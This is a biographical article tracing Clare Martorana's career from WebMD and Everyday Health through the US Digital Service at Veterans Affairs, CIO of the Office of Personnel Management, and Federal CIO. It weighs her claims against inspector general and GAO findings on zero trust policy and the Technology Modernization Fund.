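# Clare Martorana's career from WebMD to US Federal Chief Information Officer

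## From health websites to Veterans Affairs, before 2019

Clare Martorana, an American technology executive, was the US government's Federal Chief Information Officer under President Joe Biden, from March 2021 to January 2025. She entered government in 2016 after a career in commercial health websites. Her known posts are:

- Until 2014: senior vice president, general manager and editor-at-large at WebMD, a publisher of health information.
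- From July 2014: executive vice president, later president of the consumer business, at Everyday Health, another health publisher.
- 2016 to early 2019: member of the US Digital Service team at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).
- February 2019 to March 2021: chief information officer of the Office of Personnel Management.
- March 2021 to January 2025: Federal Chief Information Officer.

Each large federal agency has a chief information officer (CIO), the executive responsible for its information technology. The Federal CIO sets technology policy for all of these agencies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and issues binding management rules to agencies. The president fills the post without Senate confirmation, as IT Brew's *The federal government's new CIO is a Palantir alum* (2025) noted when Martorana's successor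 arrived. On a 2022 panel for Girl Geek X, a network for women in technology, Martorana described the job as coordinating among 24 very large agencies and about 140 small ones.

Sources disagree on whether she was the fifth or sixth Federal CIO. Congress created the post in the E-Government Act of 2002, but its holder was then called the administrator of an OMB office, and the title "Federal CIO" dates from the Obama administration. Nextgov's *Biden Names Federal CIO to Lead Governmentwide Modernization Efforts* (2021) counted her as the sixth person to hold the newer title. Vivek Kundra, Steven VanRoekel, Tony Scott and Suzette Kent held it before her, which would make her the fifth. The extra name is probably Basil Parker, who held the post briefly at the end of the first Trump administration and whom some accounts skip. The Hill's *Biden appoints Clare Martorana as federal CIO* (2021),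 for instance, had Maria Roat filling in from Kent's departure in 2020 until Martorana took over. Counting from the 2002 law adds Mark Forman and Karen Evans, which would make Martorana the seventh or eighth.

The US Digital Service (USDS), which brought Martorana into government, was a White House unit that recruited technologists for limited terms to repair public services. It dated from 2014. Matt Cutts, its head at the time, traced its origin to the failure of Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, in an interview with Farrell (2018), *This simple technological fix helped veterans get health benefits*. Its stated aims, in the U.S. Digital Service's *Our mission*, went beyond rescue work: they included spreading better digital practice through the agencies and changing how the government buys digital services. USDS staff worked beside an agency's own civil servants, so a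 recruit like Martorana spent her days at VA, not at the White House. (In January 2025 an executive order turned the unit into the United States DOGE Service, as Nextgov/FCW's *Gregory Barbaccia named federal CIO* (2025) reported.)

### WebMD and Everyday Health

Martorana, a New York native, worked at WebMD for more than a decade, according to *Clare Martorana*, a short profile in the trade outlet FedScoop (Reynolds, 2020). An undated entry for the IAC Award lists her as senior vice president and general manager of consumer services, and Nan Forte as executive vice president for the same services, so Martorana apparently did not head WebMD's whole consumer side. Her duties included day-to-day operations and the partnerships that extended the WebMD brand, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *President Biden Names Clare Martorana as Federal CIO*, which summarizes her LinkedIn profile.

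The only audience figure attached to her WebMD years, more than 100 million unique users a month, comes from the Global Wellness Institute's speaker biography, *Clare Martorana*, which also credits her with making the brand a household name. The biography does not give the year or the measuring firm, and a network's total audience is poor evidence of what one manager added.

On 8 July 2014 Everyday Health (2014) announced Clare Martorana's appointment as executive vice president of consumer health and wellness, reporting to its chief operating officer, Paul Slavin. The company put its average monthly audience in 2013 at 43 million consumers and 500,000 health professionals. She was to attract more consumers, get them more involved in managing their health, and work with the sales staff on new ways to make money from the platform. In the same release, the company's chief executive, Ben Wolin,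 described the pharmaceutical industry as a key partner and source of revenue.

Martorana was president of only part of Everyday Health. CIO Dive, drawing on LinkedIn, described her as president of its consumer division, which had more than 25 digital properties according to the Potomac Officers Club summary. Official biographies later called her "President at Everyday Health", and she told Congress in 2020 that she had been "President of Everyday Health". Her speaker's page, Girl Geek X's *Clare Martorana*, more precisely calls her "a President". None of these accounts dates her promotion, but it must have come between July 2014 and her move to government in 2016.

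Little is documented about Martorana's career before WebMD. In her *Statement of Clare Martorana* (2020) to a House subcommittee, she claimed over 20 years of such work but named only WebMD and Everyday Health, which together account for perhaps 12 or 13 of those years. The Everyday Health release and the Global Wellness Institute biography both credit her with leading three online companies but do not name them. Zonebourse's *Clare A. Martorana*, an entry on a financial-data site, lists an undated post as chief operating officer of Oncology, Inc., and an undergraduate degree from the College of Saint Elizabeth. An aggregator's entry is not enough on its own to establish that she held the Oncology post.

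### Why she joined the government

In her 2020 testimony, Martorana explained her move into government only by saying that she "felt compelled" to improve the digital experiences that people and businesses have with government. On the Girl Geek X panel two years later, she said she had read a WIRED article about President Obama's technology team, followed a link at the bottom and filled in an application, without expecting anyone to call. She nearly ruled herself out because her background was in management and product work and she assumed that the US Digital Service (USDS) wanted engineers. She expected to stay a year.

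She also described a family motive and a political one in Global Government Forum's *‘Focus on the customer is the rallying point’* (2023). Her parents were social workers, and her mother resettled refugees. The public mood during the 2016 contest between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton troubled her, and she wanted to help change it. These accounts are broadly consistent, but all of them are recollections, and the WIRED story comes from a recruiting event where she appeared with the head of USDS and urged listeners not to rule themselves out either.

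### Vets.gov before her arrival

VA provides health care, pensions and other benefits to more than nine million veterans. Its websites were organized around its internal divisions. The Belfer Center's August 2020 case study, *Improving Veterans’ Digital Experience Across Presidential Administrations*, describes how a veteran in 2013 might read about a benefit on one site, apply on a second and check progress on a third, with separate logins. According to the U.S. Digital Service's 2016 report, *Simplifying Veteran-facing Services with Vets.gov*, there were 514 public-facing sites. The online application for health care was a fillable PDF that gave an error message to 70 per cent of the people who tried to open it, because their browsers did not use Adobe's software by default.

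Marina Nitze, VA's chief technology officer from 2013, recruited the first USDS agency team to work on the problem. Her team launched a separate website, Vets.gov, on 11 November 2015 and added products one at a time after testing them with veterans. It released the new health care application on 30 June 2016. Online applications rose from 62 a day to more than 500, according to the USDS report. The figure of 62 is doubtful, since the same report puts online applications in 2015 at a tenth of 582,000, or about 160 a day. But VA received 41,000 applications in the first 60 days of the new form, nearly 700 a day, which is more than four times even the higher figure.

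That early success came before Martorana joined. The Belfer Center study places her arrival around November 2016, among Nitze's preparations for the change of president. She has credited the earlier team, telling Global Government Forum that it "had done tremendous work cutting the roads".

### Her part in the team

Nitze was a political appointee and had to leave in January 2017. The Belfer Center study presents Martorana and Stacey Langer, the team's new director, as the two people Nitze counted on to keep the team producing through the gap that followed. Charles Worthington took over as chief technology officer in May 2017, and Marcy Jacobs became team lead the same month. That summer Jacobs and Martorana led weekly briefings for the Office of American Innovation, the White House office under Jared Kushner, to secure political cover for Vets.gov because groups inside VA were trying to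 reopen decisions from the previous administration. This is the most specific evidence of what Martorana herself did at VA, and it carries some weight because the study cites interviews with Nitze, Worthington and a White House official rather than with her.

According to the Potomac Officers Club's summary of her LinkedIn profile, she was also the Vets.gov team and product lead. Langer had been product lead before becoming director, so Martorana may have inherited that job. Product work continued at a good pace. The U.S. Digital Service's *Simplifying Veteran-facing Services through Vets.gov*, from late 2017, lists a tool for following appeals, a way to save a half-finished form, and a statement of remaining education benefits. The team also let people sign in with a Defense Department credential that many veterans already had, and the number of users signing in doubled within months.

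The White House overstated Martorana's role in its 2021 appointment notice, which credited her with "establishing the agency's enterprise-wide Digital Modernization effort". She had testified that she worked on the team that did so. The Belfer Center study gives Worthington the main credit for bringing together executives from across VA in what became the Digital Modernization Council and getting them to agree on common principles.

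Accounts also differ on how long she served. She told Congress that she spent two years on the VA team, which fits an arrival in late 2016 and a move to the Office of Personnel Management in February 2019. The Hill reported almost five years at USDS, and the Potomac Officers Club more than four. Her 2019 move rules out both figures, and the Hill article reproduces a USDS message with the right dates. The longer figures probably count her whole government service.

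### The merger into VA.gov

By 2018, Vets.gov had added to the number of sites veterans had to find. It drew 1.8 million users a month, while the department's main site, VA.gov, drew about 10 million visitors, according to GovCIO Media's *USDS Builds One-Stop Shop on the New VA.Gov*. The team decided to drop the Vets.gov brand and rebuild VA.gov around the work it had done for Vets.gov.

Martorana attributed this to the staff. She told Global Government Forum that Vets.gov had "a brand problem" because career employees rejected a name that was not their department's. Jacobs gave a different reason on the night of the launch, in Nextgov's *After Listening to Veterans, VA Put All Its Services on One Website* (2018). He said veterans did not want separate sites for benefits and health, and expected a single entry point. The Belfer Center study supports Jacobs with research among 3,400 veterans,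 who could not see why VA had so many brands. It also credits Worthington with the idea of a merger. Both reasons may well have counted, but evidence from the time supports the one about veterans, whereas Martorana was looking back after five years.

Work on the new VA.gov began in February 2018, according to FCW's *VA.gov relaunches as front door to benefits, services* (2018). The designers looked for the 20 or so tasks that accounted for most visits and put those first. They also had to deal with inconsistent writing, since about two thousand people wrote content for the site and few used the same style. The team opened a public preview months before the launch and gradually moved Vets.gov visitors to the new site. It switched everyone over on the evening of 7 November 2018, and most of the launch staff went home three hours later.

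The measured results are good but not very precise. The U.S. Digital Service (USDS) paper *Simplifying Veteran‑facing services through VA.gov* reports that average satisfaction with the rebuilt pages rose about 30 per cent, from 53 to over 69, and that the site handled nearly 1.7 million logins a month. The Belfer Center study reports that satisfaction rose by over 20 per cent and online health care applications by 52 per cent in the following months. These are simple before-and-after comparisons, and the first set is USDS's account of its own project. Some of USDS's other totals are hard to interpret. For example, the 9,000 health care applications it reports since the relaunch would be less than three weeks' worth at the 2016 rate, so that count may cover only a short period.

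It is impossible to say how much of this was Martorana's work. Coverage at the time in FCW and Nextgov quoted Jacobs and did not mention Martorana. Jacobs won a Service to America Medal for Vets.gov, and the Department of Veterans Affairs singled out Jacobs's leadership when it announced the award. The Belfer Center study emphasizes the work of the hundreds of career employees and contractors behind the site. On leaving government, Martorana similarly said in Global Government Forum's *The power of partnerships* (2025) that much of the progress in federal digital services "started before I joined".

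### New services on old systems

The relaunch changed what veterans saw far more than it changed the underlying record systems. Martorana argued for this approach more generally at a U.S. Senate hearing in September 2021, published as *Existing Resources and Innovations Needed to Replace Legacy IT* (2022). She said that old does not always mean bad, and that on top of an old but secure system "we can still deliver modern customer experiences to the public".

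The usual tool for this is an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. Suppose a veteran wants to check the status of a disability claim. The veteran logs in to the new website, which confirms their identity and requests the claim's status through the API. The old system looks up the record and returns a few items of data, perhaps a claim number, a stage and a date, which the website turns into a plain sentence. The website can send a similar request to a separate prescription system and show both answers on one page. Nobody has to move the records or rewrite the old programs. This arrangement makes possible the kind of logged-in page that Jacobs described at the launch, with claims, appointments and refills together.

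Martorana's condition that the old system be secure matters because an API opens a path into that system from a public website. VONAPP, a VA site for benefit applications that dated from 2001, failed this condition. It had critical security problems, and it also did not work on phones. The team rebuilt its forms on Vets.gov and shut VONAPP down in November 2017, which saved $256,872 a year.

The old system must also be able to process what the new one sends. The 2016 health care application pushed submissions past 500 a day, but back-end processing was prone to errors that staff often had to correct by hand, which they had managed while few people applied online. According to the Belfer Center study, Nitze was ordered to turn off the new form and refused. The website and processing teams needed several hectic weeks to get the applications moving.

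## Chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management, 2019 to 2021

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) manages human resources policy and retirement benefits for federal civilian workers. On 7 February OPM (2019) announced Martorana as its new CIO, with David Nesting, a former director of engineering at USDS, as her deputy.

Martorana gave the fullest account of her two years at OPM herself, in a written statement and oral evidence to a House subcommittee on 3 August 2020. OPM's inspector general, the agency's independent auditor, examined many of the same systems, so a good part of what she said can be checked.

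### The agency in 2019

In 2015 OPM disclosed breaches that exposed the personal information of more than 20 million people, including data from background investigations. At the 2020 hearing, which the House Committee on Oversight and Reform published as *FITARA 10.0* (2020), Representative Stephen Lynch recalled that OPM had not even encrypted Social Security numbers.

Earlier CIOs had already made some of the repairs. According to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Top Management Challenges for Fiscal Year 2020* (2019), the agency had since encrypted its most sensitive systems and required a second proof of identity to enter the network. But fewer than 10 per cent of its major systems required that second proof themselves, so an intruder already on the network could open many of the others with a username and password. OPM said many of its old applications could not support anything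 stronger, so they needed replacing for security as much as for convenience.

Martorana described herself as the seventh CIO in about seven years. The inspector general counted seven since 2015, a faster turnover, and noted that the modernization plan had changed with each of them. OPM spent more than $45 million on one earlier plan, for two new data centers, then abandoned it without moving any applications. Martorana also found vacancies in key supervisory jobs and no enterprise architecture, a map of an organization's systems and how they fit together.

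Her office drew its money from seven funding streams. She told the subcommittee that in business she had been able to send money where the need was greatest, but at OPM she could not. The inspector general also reported that the agency had no reliable way to work out what its technology services cost or to charge its program offices for them. Martorana asked Congress for a working capital fund under the CIO's control, which would let OPM save money for technology and spend it over several years.

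It was also unclear whether OPM would survive. In June 2018 the Trump administration proposed moving most of it into the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, and in May 2019 it sent Congress a formal proposal. Nobody introduced the bill, and that December Congress barred the transfers until it had received an independent study, due in March 2021. The merger plan was therefore unresolved for almost all of Martorana's time at OPM. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Top Management Challenges for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021) concluded that the agency had lost talent because of the years of uncertainty. Martorana was trying to recruit during that period.

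### Moving the mainframe and separating from Defense

Many of OPM's old applications ran on a mainframe, a large central computer. It was in a data center more than 20 feet below ground at the agency's Washington headquarters, in a flood zone. Martorana rated the data center below Tier 1, the lowest grade on the industry's reliability scale.

The mainframe also ran another department's work. After the breach, Congress and the president transferred background investigations from OPM to the Defense Department. OPM's investigations bureau, with about 3,000 staff, became part of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) on 1 October 2019. The bureau's software was harder to move than its staff because it was closely tied to OPM's other systems on the same mainframe. Until someone separated them, OPM had to run and secure systems for a national security mission that now belonged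 to the Defense Department.

The work went in stages:

- **By mid-July 2020:** Martorana's staff separated the background-check systems from OPM's own and moved the mainframe to a commercial data center in Boyers, Pennsylvania, run by the company Iron Mountain.
- **1 October 2020:** DCSA took ownership of the background-check systems, including responsibility for maintaining them and for their security documents.
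- **To September 2021, as planned:** OPM went on running the underlying infrastructure, and DCSA paid it to do so.

Martorana told the subcommittee that her office had finished the separation 2.5 months before a legal deadline of 1 October 2020, and that many people had said it could not be done. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Top Management Challenges for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020) confirms that OPM separated the systems successfully, but the deadline is less clear. According to the inspector general, the law required the Defense Department to begin carrying out its transfer plan by 1 October 2020, and a later executive order brought the transfer itself forward by a year. Martorana also told Lynch at the same hearing that her staff were still running DCSA's systems every day "as we are decoupling", so OPM had finished its part early, but DCSA was not yet ready to take over the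 rest.

The account of the move to Boyers comes from Martorana's testimony under oath a few weeks after it happened. The inspector general's October report does not mention it. Martorana also said that a disaster recovery environment was in place. The move removed the danger of flooding, but the old applications still needed replacing. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2020) found that OPM still struggled to update and test its contingency plans, but the audit work ended in August, too soon to judge the new site.

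The separation was also expensive for OPM. The bureau had brought in $2.24 billion in its last year there, and its departure left a budget gap of $70 million. It had also contributed about $18 million more to shared technology services than it used. The separation left Martorana's office with a simpler set of systems but less money to replace them. DCSA's payments and extra appropriations covered the budget gap in fiscal years 2020 and 2021, according to the inspector general, but OPM still needed a long-term solution.

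### Laptops, telework and the call center

Martorana reported that her office had deployed 2,750 new laptops at an agency of about 2,800 employees, with one net new hire and no additional funding. The office also moved staff to cloud email and began replacing laptops on a four-year cycle. When the pandemic began in March 2020, nearly everyone already had a laptop to take home.

Her staff also expanded the virtual private network, the encrypted connection that people working at home use to reach internal systems. On average, about 4,500 people used it at once, less than half its capacity. That was more than OPM's workforce, because the network also served about 11,000 DCSA employees and contractors. She reported no agency-wide outages or security events.

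The CARES Act, a pandemic relief law, gave OPM $12.1 million for technology to support telework and later modernization. This was only about a twentieth of what consultants estimated the first phase of modernization would cost. Staff from the procurement, privacy, finance, legal and technology offices reviewed purchases together, which Martorana regarded as a model for future projects.

The call center for federal retirees was in worse shape. At busy times its system limited incoming calls, and people heard a busy signal with no explanation. The software that distributed calls needed frequent resets, and each reset cut off everyone in the queue. Dale Cabaniss, then OPM's director, visited in January 2020 and was troubled enough to have Martorana call in USDS, according to the inspector general. Cabaniss put the deputy CIO in charge of the project.

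In April and May, OPM staff and the consulting firm McKinsey spent five weeks on the problems USDS had identified. They found that many people were calling with simple questions or to reset a password on the retirees' website. The team recommended plainer web pages, better search and self-service password resets. OPM also upgraded the phone lines and let callers request a callback without losing their place in line.

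Martorana told Congress that the project cut sign-in failures by 47 per cent and failures caused by wrongly formatted claim numbers by 99 per cent. She gave no starting numbers or measurement period, and the inspector general's account of the project includes neither figure. In a later text carried by FEDweek, the inspector general credited improvements to the website and outreach with reducing routine calls and password reset requests, which gives her claims some indirect support.

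Waiting times also fell. Callers waited 12 minutes on average between October 2018 and July 2019, according to Federal News Network's *IG’s concerns over OPM-GSA merger persist as reorganization remains in flux*. In fiscal year 2020 the average was 6 minutes and 18 seconds, still above the five-minute target. But more than half of that fiscal year came before the project, and the average may leave out people who never got into the queue.

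### The C+ and the systems behind it

The hearing was about FITARA, the 2014 law that strengthened agency CIOs' authority over technology spending. On the subcommittee's FITARA scorecard, OPM had a C+, which put it in the lowest group because no agency had failed this time. When the chairman, Gerald Connolly, called the grade a C minus, Martorana corrected him. OPM was the only one of the 24 agencies without an A for managing software licenses. Martorana expected OPM's overall grade to rise to about a B within six months, because the mainframe move would let it close data centers and it had used the pandemic money to buy a tool to inventory its software.

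A FITARA grade mostly measures how an agency manages technology and is a poor guide to whether its systems are safe. Given the breach, Connolly pressed her on security, and she replied that "all safeguards and standards are being operated at the highest level". The inspector general's security audit, which covered the months before and just after the hearing, does not support that claim. The inspector general rated OPM's overall program at level 2 of 5, meaning the agency had documented its policies but did not apply them consistently.

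The overall score is the most common score across eight areas, which varied widely. OPM reached level 4 in incident response and security training, but level 1 in risk management. The auditors also found that its hardware inventory lacked adequate information on locations, serial numbers and system owners. Martorana had told Congress that the laptop project had established a process for tracking equipment throughout its life. If so, the process did not yet cover the rest of the agency's hardware. Some of the audit's recommendations dated from 2014, long before she arrived.

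Retirement processing had changed even less. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in May 2019 that OPM blamed its delays on paper applications and manual processing, too few staff, and incomplete forms. GAO's *Federal Retirement* noted that OPM was planning an electronic application but had no timetable or cost estimate for modernizing its technology. During the pandemic, Martorana's office successfully tested electronic submission with one payroll provider, but she said extending it to the others would require more money.

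The average time to process a retirement application rose from 56 days in September 2019 to 64 days for October 2019 to May 2020, against a target of 60. The inspector general could not find one clear cause, so the increase is weak evidence about the technology. But the old paper process also added to the call center's problems, because many retirees were phoning about the partial pensions they received while OPM worked through their applications. Better phone software could not shorten that wait.

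As an example of the agency's condition, Martorana cited its system for routing executive correspondence, which dated from 2006. It failed several times a day and generated dozens of calls to the help desk, so staff handled the letters on paper.

### Her plan and her successor

Martorana concluded from problems like these that an agency must stabilize its systems before it modernizes them. She argued that there was little point in moving applications to the cloud while the basic equipment kept breaking. Her plan therefore began with infrastructure, staffing and agency-wide systems, and left a fully digital path from hiring to retirement for a second phase. Nextgov's *‘For the First Time In Many Years,’ OPM Has a Plan* (2020) reported that she hired consultants to check that the plan was feasible. McKinsey estimated that the first phase would cost $205 million to $234 million over three years,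 plus $55 million a year to maintain the result.

The inspector general credited her with "a persuasive vision with a detailed plan", the first such combination at OPM in many years. The same office had repeatedly criticized the agency for starting projects without a proper business case or cost estimate. The auditors said the plan's success would depend on money and support from OPM's leaders.

She also wanted OPM to treat its services as products. Instead of just delivering what it promised by a certain date, a team would watch people use the service, measure where they failed and keep changing it for as long as it existed. The team did this on a small scale in the call-center work, where it learned why people were phoning and looked for ways to spare them the call.

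OPM did not have the people the plan needed. Martorana warned Connolly that experts on the oldest systems were retiring with knowledge that nobody had properly written down. She wanted to bring in younger and different people, and told FedScoop that developing existing staff was as important as recruiting. She and Nesting had both come from USDS, which hired people for limited terms. That model attracts technologists who do not want a government career, but it does little for continuity, which was one of OPM's worst problems, and Martorana left after 25 months.

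Guy Cavallo, her principal deputy, became acting CIO when she moved to the White House in March 2021, and later took the post permanently. In The Business of Government's *A Conversation with Guy Cavallo* (2023), he described vacancies in key jobs, including enterprise architect and chief technology officer, and said that about 85 per cent of his leadership team was new. He was still stabilizing the infrastructure he had inherited. Martorana had presented the speed of the transfer to the Defense Department as an achievement, but Cavallo said the transfer had happened so quickly that there was little time to work out its full cost, and that it had left his budget "very strained".

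Cavallo also had to replace the retirees' contact center, cut five sets of office software to one, and introduce zero trust, a security approach that checks every user, device and request instead of trusting whatever is inside the network. In October 2022 the inspector general still listed obsolete critical applications and outdated infrastructure among OPM's problems, according to Government Executive's *Tech Woes Still Trouble OPM, Watchdog Says* (2022). The wording was almost the same as in 2020. GovCIO Media & Research's *Outgoing OPM CIO Reflects on Two-Year Cloud Sprint* reported that Cavallo had moved hundreds of applications to the cloud by the time he retired, after nearly four years at the agency.

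Retirement processing took longest to modernize. Five of GAO's six recommendations from 2019 were still open in late 2023, according to FedSmith's *OPM Has Work to Do to Improve Retirement Applications Process* (2023), partly because OPM still relied on paper. OPM piloted an online application in 2024. That December, the Technology Modernization Fund, whose board Martorana chaired by then, announced an investment in OPM's retirement systems.

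## Federal CIO: security, funding and online services, 2021 to 2025

President Biden announced Martorana's appointment on 9 March 2021, a year into the pandemic and while agencies were still dealing with the SolarWinds hack. Foreign intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software, and thousands of customers, including federal agencies, had installed them before the attack came to light in December 2020. Martorana told Global Government Forum as she left office that it was "one of the most catastrophic cybersecurity events of my life". Federal News Network wrote in an early 2023 review of her first two years that the hack's overall effect on agencies had been limited compared with the breach at OPM. The hack did lead to the presidential order that shaped much of her first year.

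### The powers of the post

The Federal CIO works mainly through OMB memoranda, which tell agencies what they must do. OMB issued 20 on technology during Martorana's term. Her staff, the Office of the Federal CIO (OFCIO), reviewed agencies' technology budget requests with OMB's budget examiners, according to the *2024 Impact Report* (2024), OFCIO's own account of the four years. Martorana could also bring agency CIOs together through the CIO Council. She told senators that at one meeting a CIO described a fragile system and asked the others how to fix it.

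Martorana could not run an agency's systems or appropriate money, which only Congress can do. Often an agency's own CIO controls little of the budget either. In an exit interview, Federal News Network's *Why OMB’s human-centered policy design effort is paying off*, she explained that budgets frequently go straight to an agency's programs while the CIO is left "running the plumbing". She therefore wanted an agency's other leaders to back its CIO. In an autumn 2021 speech reported by the trade outlet MeriTalk, she said she could not have done her job at OPM without the heads of finance, acquisition, personnel and privacy.

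In September 2022, Representative Jody Hice, the senior Republican on the House subcommittee that oversaw federal technology, asked whether Martorana had any real authority over agency CIOs. He cited GAO's finding that no law establishes a "Federal CIO" (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Project Federal Information Technology*, 2022). The 2002 law uses only the older title of administrator. Hice wondered what Congress could hold her accountable for without a job description. His question was fair, since the FITARA scorecard grades the agencies and not the Federal CIO. Global Government Forum later interviewed Martorana and 13 members of the CIO Council for a study that recommended giving the post more authority.

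### Old systems and yearly budgets

The government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80 per cent of it on running and maintaining existing systems, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). At the U.S. Senate hearing on 28 September 2021, Martorana said she worried most about legacy systems "whose security cannot keep pace with our adversaries", meaning those that are out of support, that nobody can patch, that break down, or that cannot meet users' needs or policy goals.

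When Senator Josh Hawley raised the Treasury's taxpayer system, which he put at 51 years old, Martorana replied that her office looked at risk rather than age. She said the Treasury had not replaced the system sooner because its staff had repeatedly reprogrammed old systems to carry out new laws, including the Affordable Care Act and pandemic relief, and that urgent work had come before long-term work.

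Her definition is useful for deciding what to replace first, because it puts a ten-year-old program that nobody can patch ahead of a secure one from the 1980s. It is less useful for counting legacy systems, since almost any system fails to meet some user need. A year later Hice was still asking whether a definition of a legacy system existed. Hawley also pointed out that seven of eight agencies had not acted on GAO's 2019 recommendations about modernization plans. Martorana said the plans were a priority but gave no date.

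She blamed part of the problem on single-year funding. Complex projects take several years, and she told the Senate that annual funding sometimes forces people to make decisions before they have a fully tested plan. She had already dealt with seven funding streams at OPM, and in 2025 she still called the budget process "challenging, full stop".

### Policy written by people from the agencies

Martorana told Federal News Network that when she received OMB's memoranda at OPM, she understood the words but did not fully grasp what OMB was trying to achieve, and that her staff then had to comply year after year. As Federal CIO, she did not want her office to write policy and start "throwing it over the wall".

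Martorana hired people who had worked inside agencies to write policy alongside the specialists. These hires had launched products, obtained security approvals, dealt with contracts and managed digital teams. The policy writers consulted agency CIOs from the start and published drafts for comment when they could. Her office also worked with OMB's budget staff to find out what agencies needed for security, so that its instructions would come with some funding.

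Martorana said that, as a result, no policy surprised the CIOs. This is her own assessment, and it does not show that agencies complied any faster. Her office's security policies are a better test because OFCIO published figures on agencies' progress.

### From SolarWinds to zero trust

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, on improving the nation's cybersecurity, on 12 May 2021. The order directed agencies to adopt modern practices, including zero trust, and OMB had to turn that into instructions. Martorana told the Senate that agencies had received 23 tasks. OMB published a draft zero trust strategy that September and received more than 100 comments in two weeks from companies, private citizens and federal employees. Martorana said the comments would make the strategy easier for agencies to act on. OMB released the final version, memorandum M-22-09, on 26 January 2022.

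Zero trust limits what an intruder can do with an employee's stolen password. On an older network, that password may open one system after another, which was the danger at OPM. Under zero trust, each system requires a second proof of identity and checks the device, so the password alone is not enough to get in. An intruder who does get into one system is still locked out of the others.

M-22-09 led agencies to write plans for using this kind of multi-factor authentication in place of passwords, and for encrypting data both in storage and in transit. Other memoranda filled in the rest:

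- **August 2021:** the first requirements for agencies to keep logs, so that investigators can trace what an intruder did.
- **October 2021:** software that watches laptops, servers and other devices for signs of attack.
- **September 2022:** steps for buying software from companies that develop it securely, which was the weakness behind SolarWinds.

Much of the credit belongs to Chris DeRusha, the federal chief information security officer for most of this period. The holder of that post works for both OMB and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which sets national strategy. Martorana told senators that she could not imagine a better team than DeRusha, National Cyber Director Chris Inglis and Jen Easterly, whose Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency handled operations. By October 2024, Michael Duffy was the acting federal chief information security officer.

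OFCIO reported in December 2024 that 52 per cent of the largest agencies had met more than 90 per cent of the order's milestones. No whole number out of the 24 such agencies comes to 52 per cent, but 12 out of 23 does, so the office probably left one out, perhaps the Defense Department. If so, 11 large agencies had not passed 90 per cent three and a half years after the order. Because the milestones differ in importance, an agency could meet most of them and still have a serious gap. OFCIO said that zero trust needed "continued effort".

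The office also cited the FITARA scorecard, on which the average cybersecurity grade rose from C to B. The rise is weak evidence of better security because the subcommittee kept changing what it graded. Hice complained in 2022 that the administration had missed a legal deadline for publishing management goals and that this had affected the cybersecurity grades.

The Impact Report's figure for growth in cybersecurity spending is wrong, or at least badly labelled. The report says spending rose from $9.9 billion in fiscal year 2022 to nearly $13 billion in the president's budget for 2025, "a 16% increase over 2 years", but that is a rise of about 30 per cent over three years. A 16 per cent rise to $13 billion would have started from about $11.2 billion, so the percentage may be the increase from 2023, printed with the 2022 figure by mistake. The $13 billion was also only a request to Congress.

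### The Technology Modernization Fund

Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) in 2017 to pay for projects that do not fit the yearly budget. An agency submits a proposal with estimates of the cost and any savings. A board chaired by the Federal CIO recommends whether to fund it. GSA, which administers the fund, signs an agreement with the agency and releases the money in instalments as the project meets milestones. Under the original rules, the agency began repaying within a year and finished within five, ideally with savings from shutting down an old system. The board could then reinvest the money.

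The fund grew enormously while Martorana chaired the board, but the money came from Congress. The American Rescue Plan Act, a pandemic relief law, added $1 billion in March 2021, the month of her appointment. It paid for 52 of the 69 investments that OFCIO counted by the end of 2024:

| Period | New investments | Amount (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2021 | 10 | $65.6 |
| 2021 | 8 | $362.9 |
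| 2022 | 17 | $208.8 |
| 2023 | 13 | $128.1 |
| 2024 | 21 | $307.1 |
| Total | 69 | $1,072.5 |

OFCIO claimed that the fund's annual investment had grown more than 18 times, from $20 million in 2018 to $362 million in 2021. Investment peaked that year, and the average over the four years was about $252 million, or 12 to 13 times the 2018 figure. Even in 2021, the fund's investments were well under 1 per cent of federal technology spending, so it could not make up for the yearly budget process that Martorana criticized.

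The board moved slowly, given that the fund had emergency money. Between the start of 2021 and the end of 2022 it committed about $572 million, while agencies had asked for over $2.8 billion. Martorana defended careful selection by saying that about 60 per cent of government technology projects fail, but she gave no source for the figure. She told Global Government Forum that the board's engineers questioned proposals "like we're spending our own money" and checked whether each team was capable of delivering. Her office also learned from the proposals when several agencies were trying to solve the same problem, and put them in touch so that they could share technical evaluations and security controls.

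### Repayment and savings

Repayment caused the sharpest disagreement. In 2021 the fund's managers offered agencies easier terms, which Martorana justified by the urgency of SolarWinds and the pandemic. She said the law had always allowed this, though nobody had used the option before. Hice accused the administration of ignoring Congress's intent. He argued that agencies were supposed to retire old systems and repay the fund from the savings, but that the board was favoring cybersecurity and customer service projects and accepting partial or even minimal repayment.

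GAO had ruled in July 2022, two months before Hice spoke, that OMB and GSA could legally set repayment below the full amount. Hice was still right that the fund had moved away from its original model. Of the 68 unclassified projects that GAO reviewed in 2026, 37 were never expected to save money. Many of those were meant to close security gaps or improve services, and a strict rule of repayment from savings would have excluded them. But each partial repayment leaves less money for the next project. In February 2024, GSA set a minimum repayment of 50 per cent for new investments, with exceptions. After Martorana left, it gave priority to full repayment, which it announced in *TMF Strengthens Longevity Through Enhanced Repayment Model* (2025).

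GAO's review is also the best independent check on the Impact Report. Both put the fund's investment at a little over $1 billion, although OFCIO counted 69 projects at 34 agencies and GAO, six months later, counted 68 at 40 agencies and offices. The Impact Report described the benefits mostly as shares of projects, such as the 52 per cent that would save government staff time and the 40 per cent that would save the public time. GAO examined financial savings, which agencies expected to total $1.06 billion across 24 projects. By June 2025, those projects had saved $13.5 million, or about 1.3 per cent of the expected total.

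GAO did not treat the low figure as a failure, because the projects expected to produce 98 per cent of the savings would not finish doing so until fiscal year 2027 or later. The forecasts are a bigger worry. A single network project at the Department of Agriculture accounts for 55 per cent of the total. VA had expected a new identity system to save $210 million, but cut its estimate to $35 million in June 2026 because it was still paying for licenses it had left out of the first calculation.

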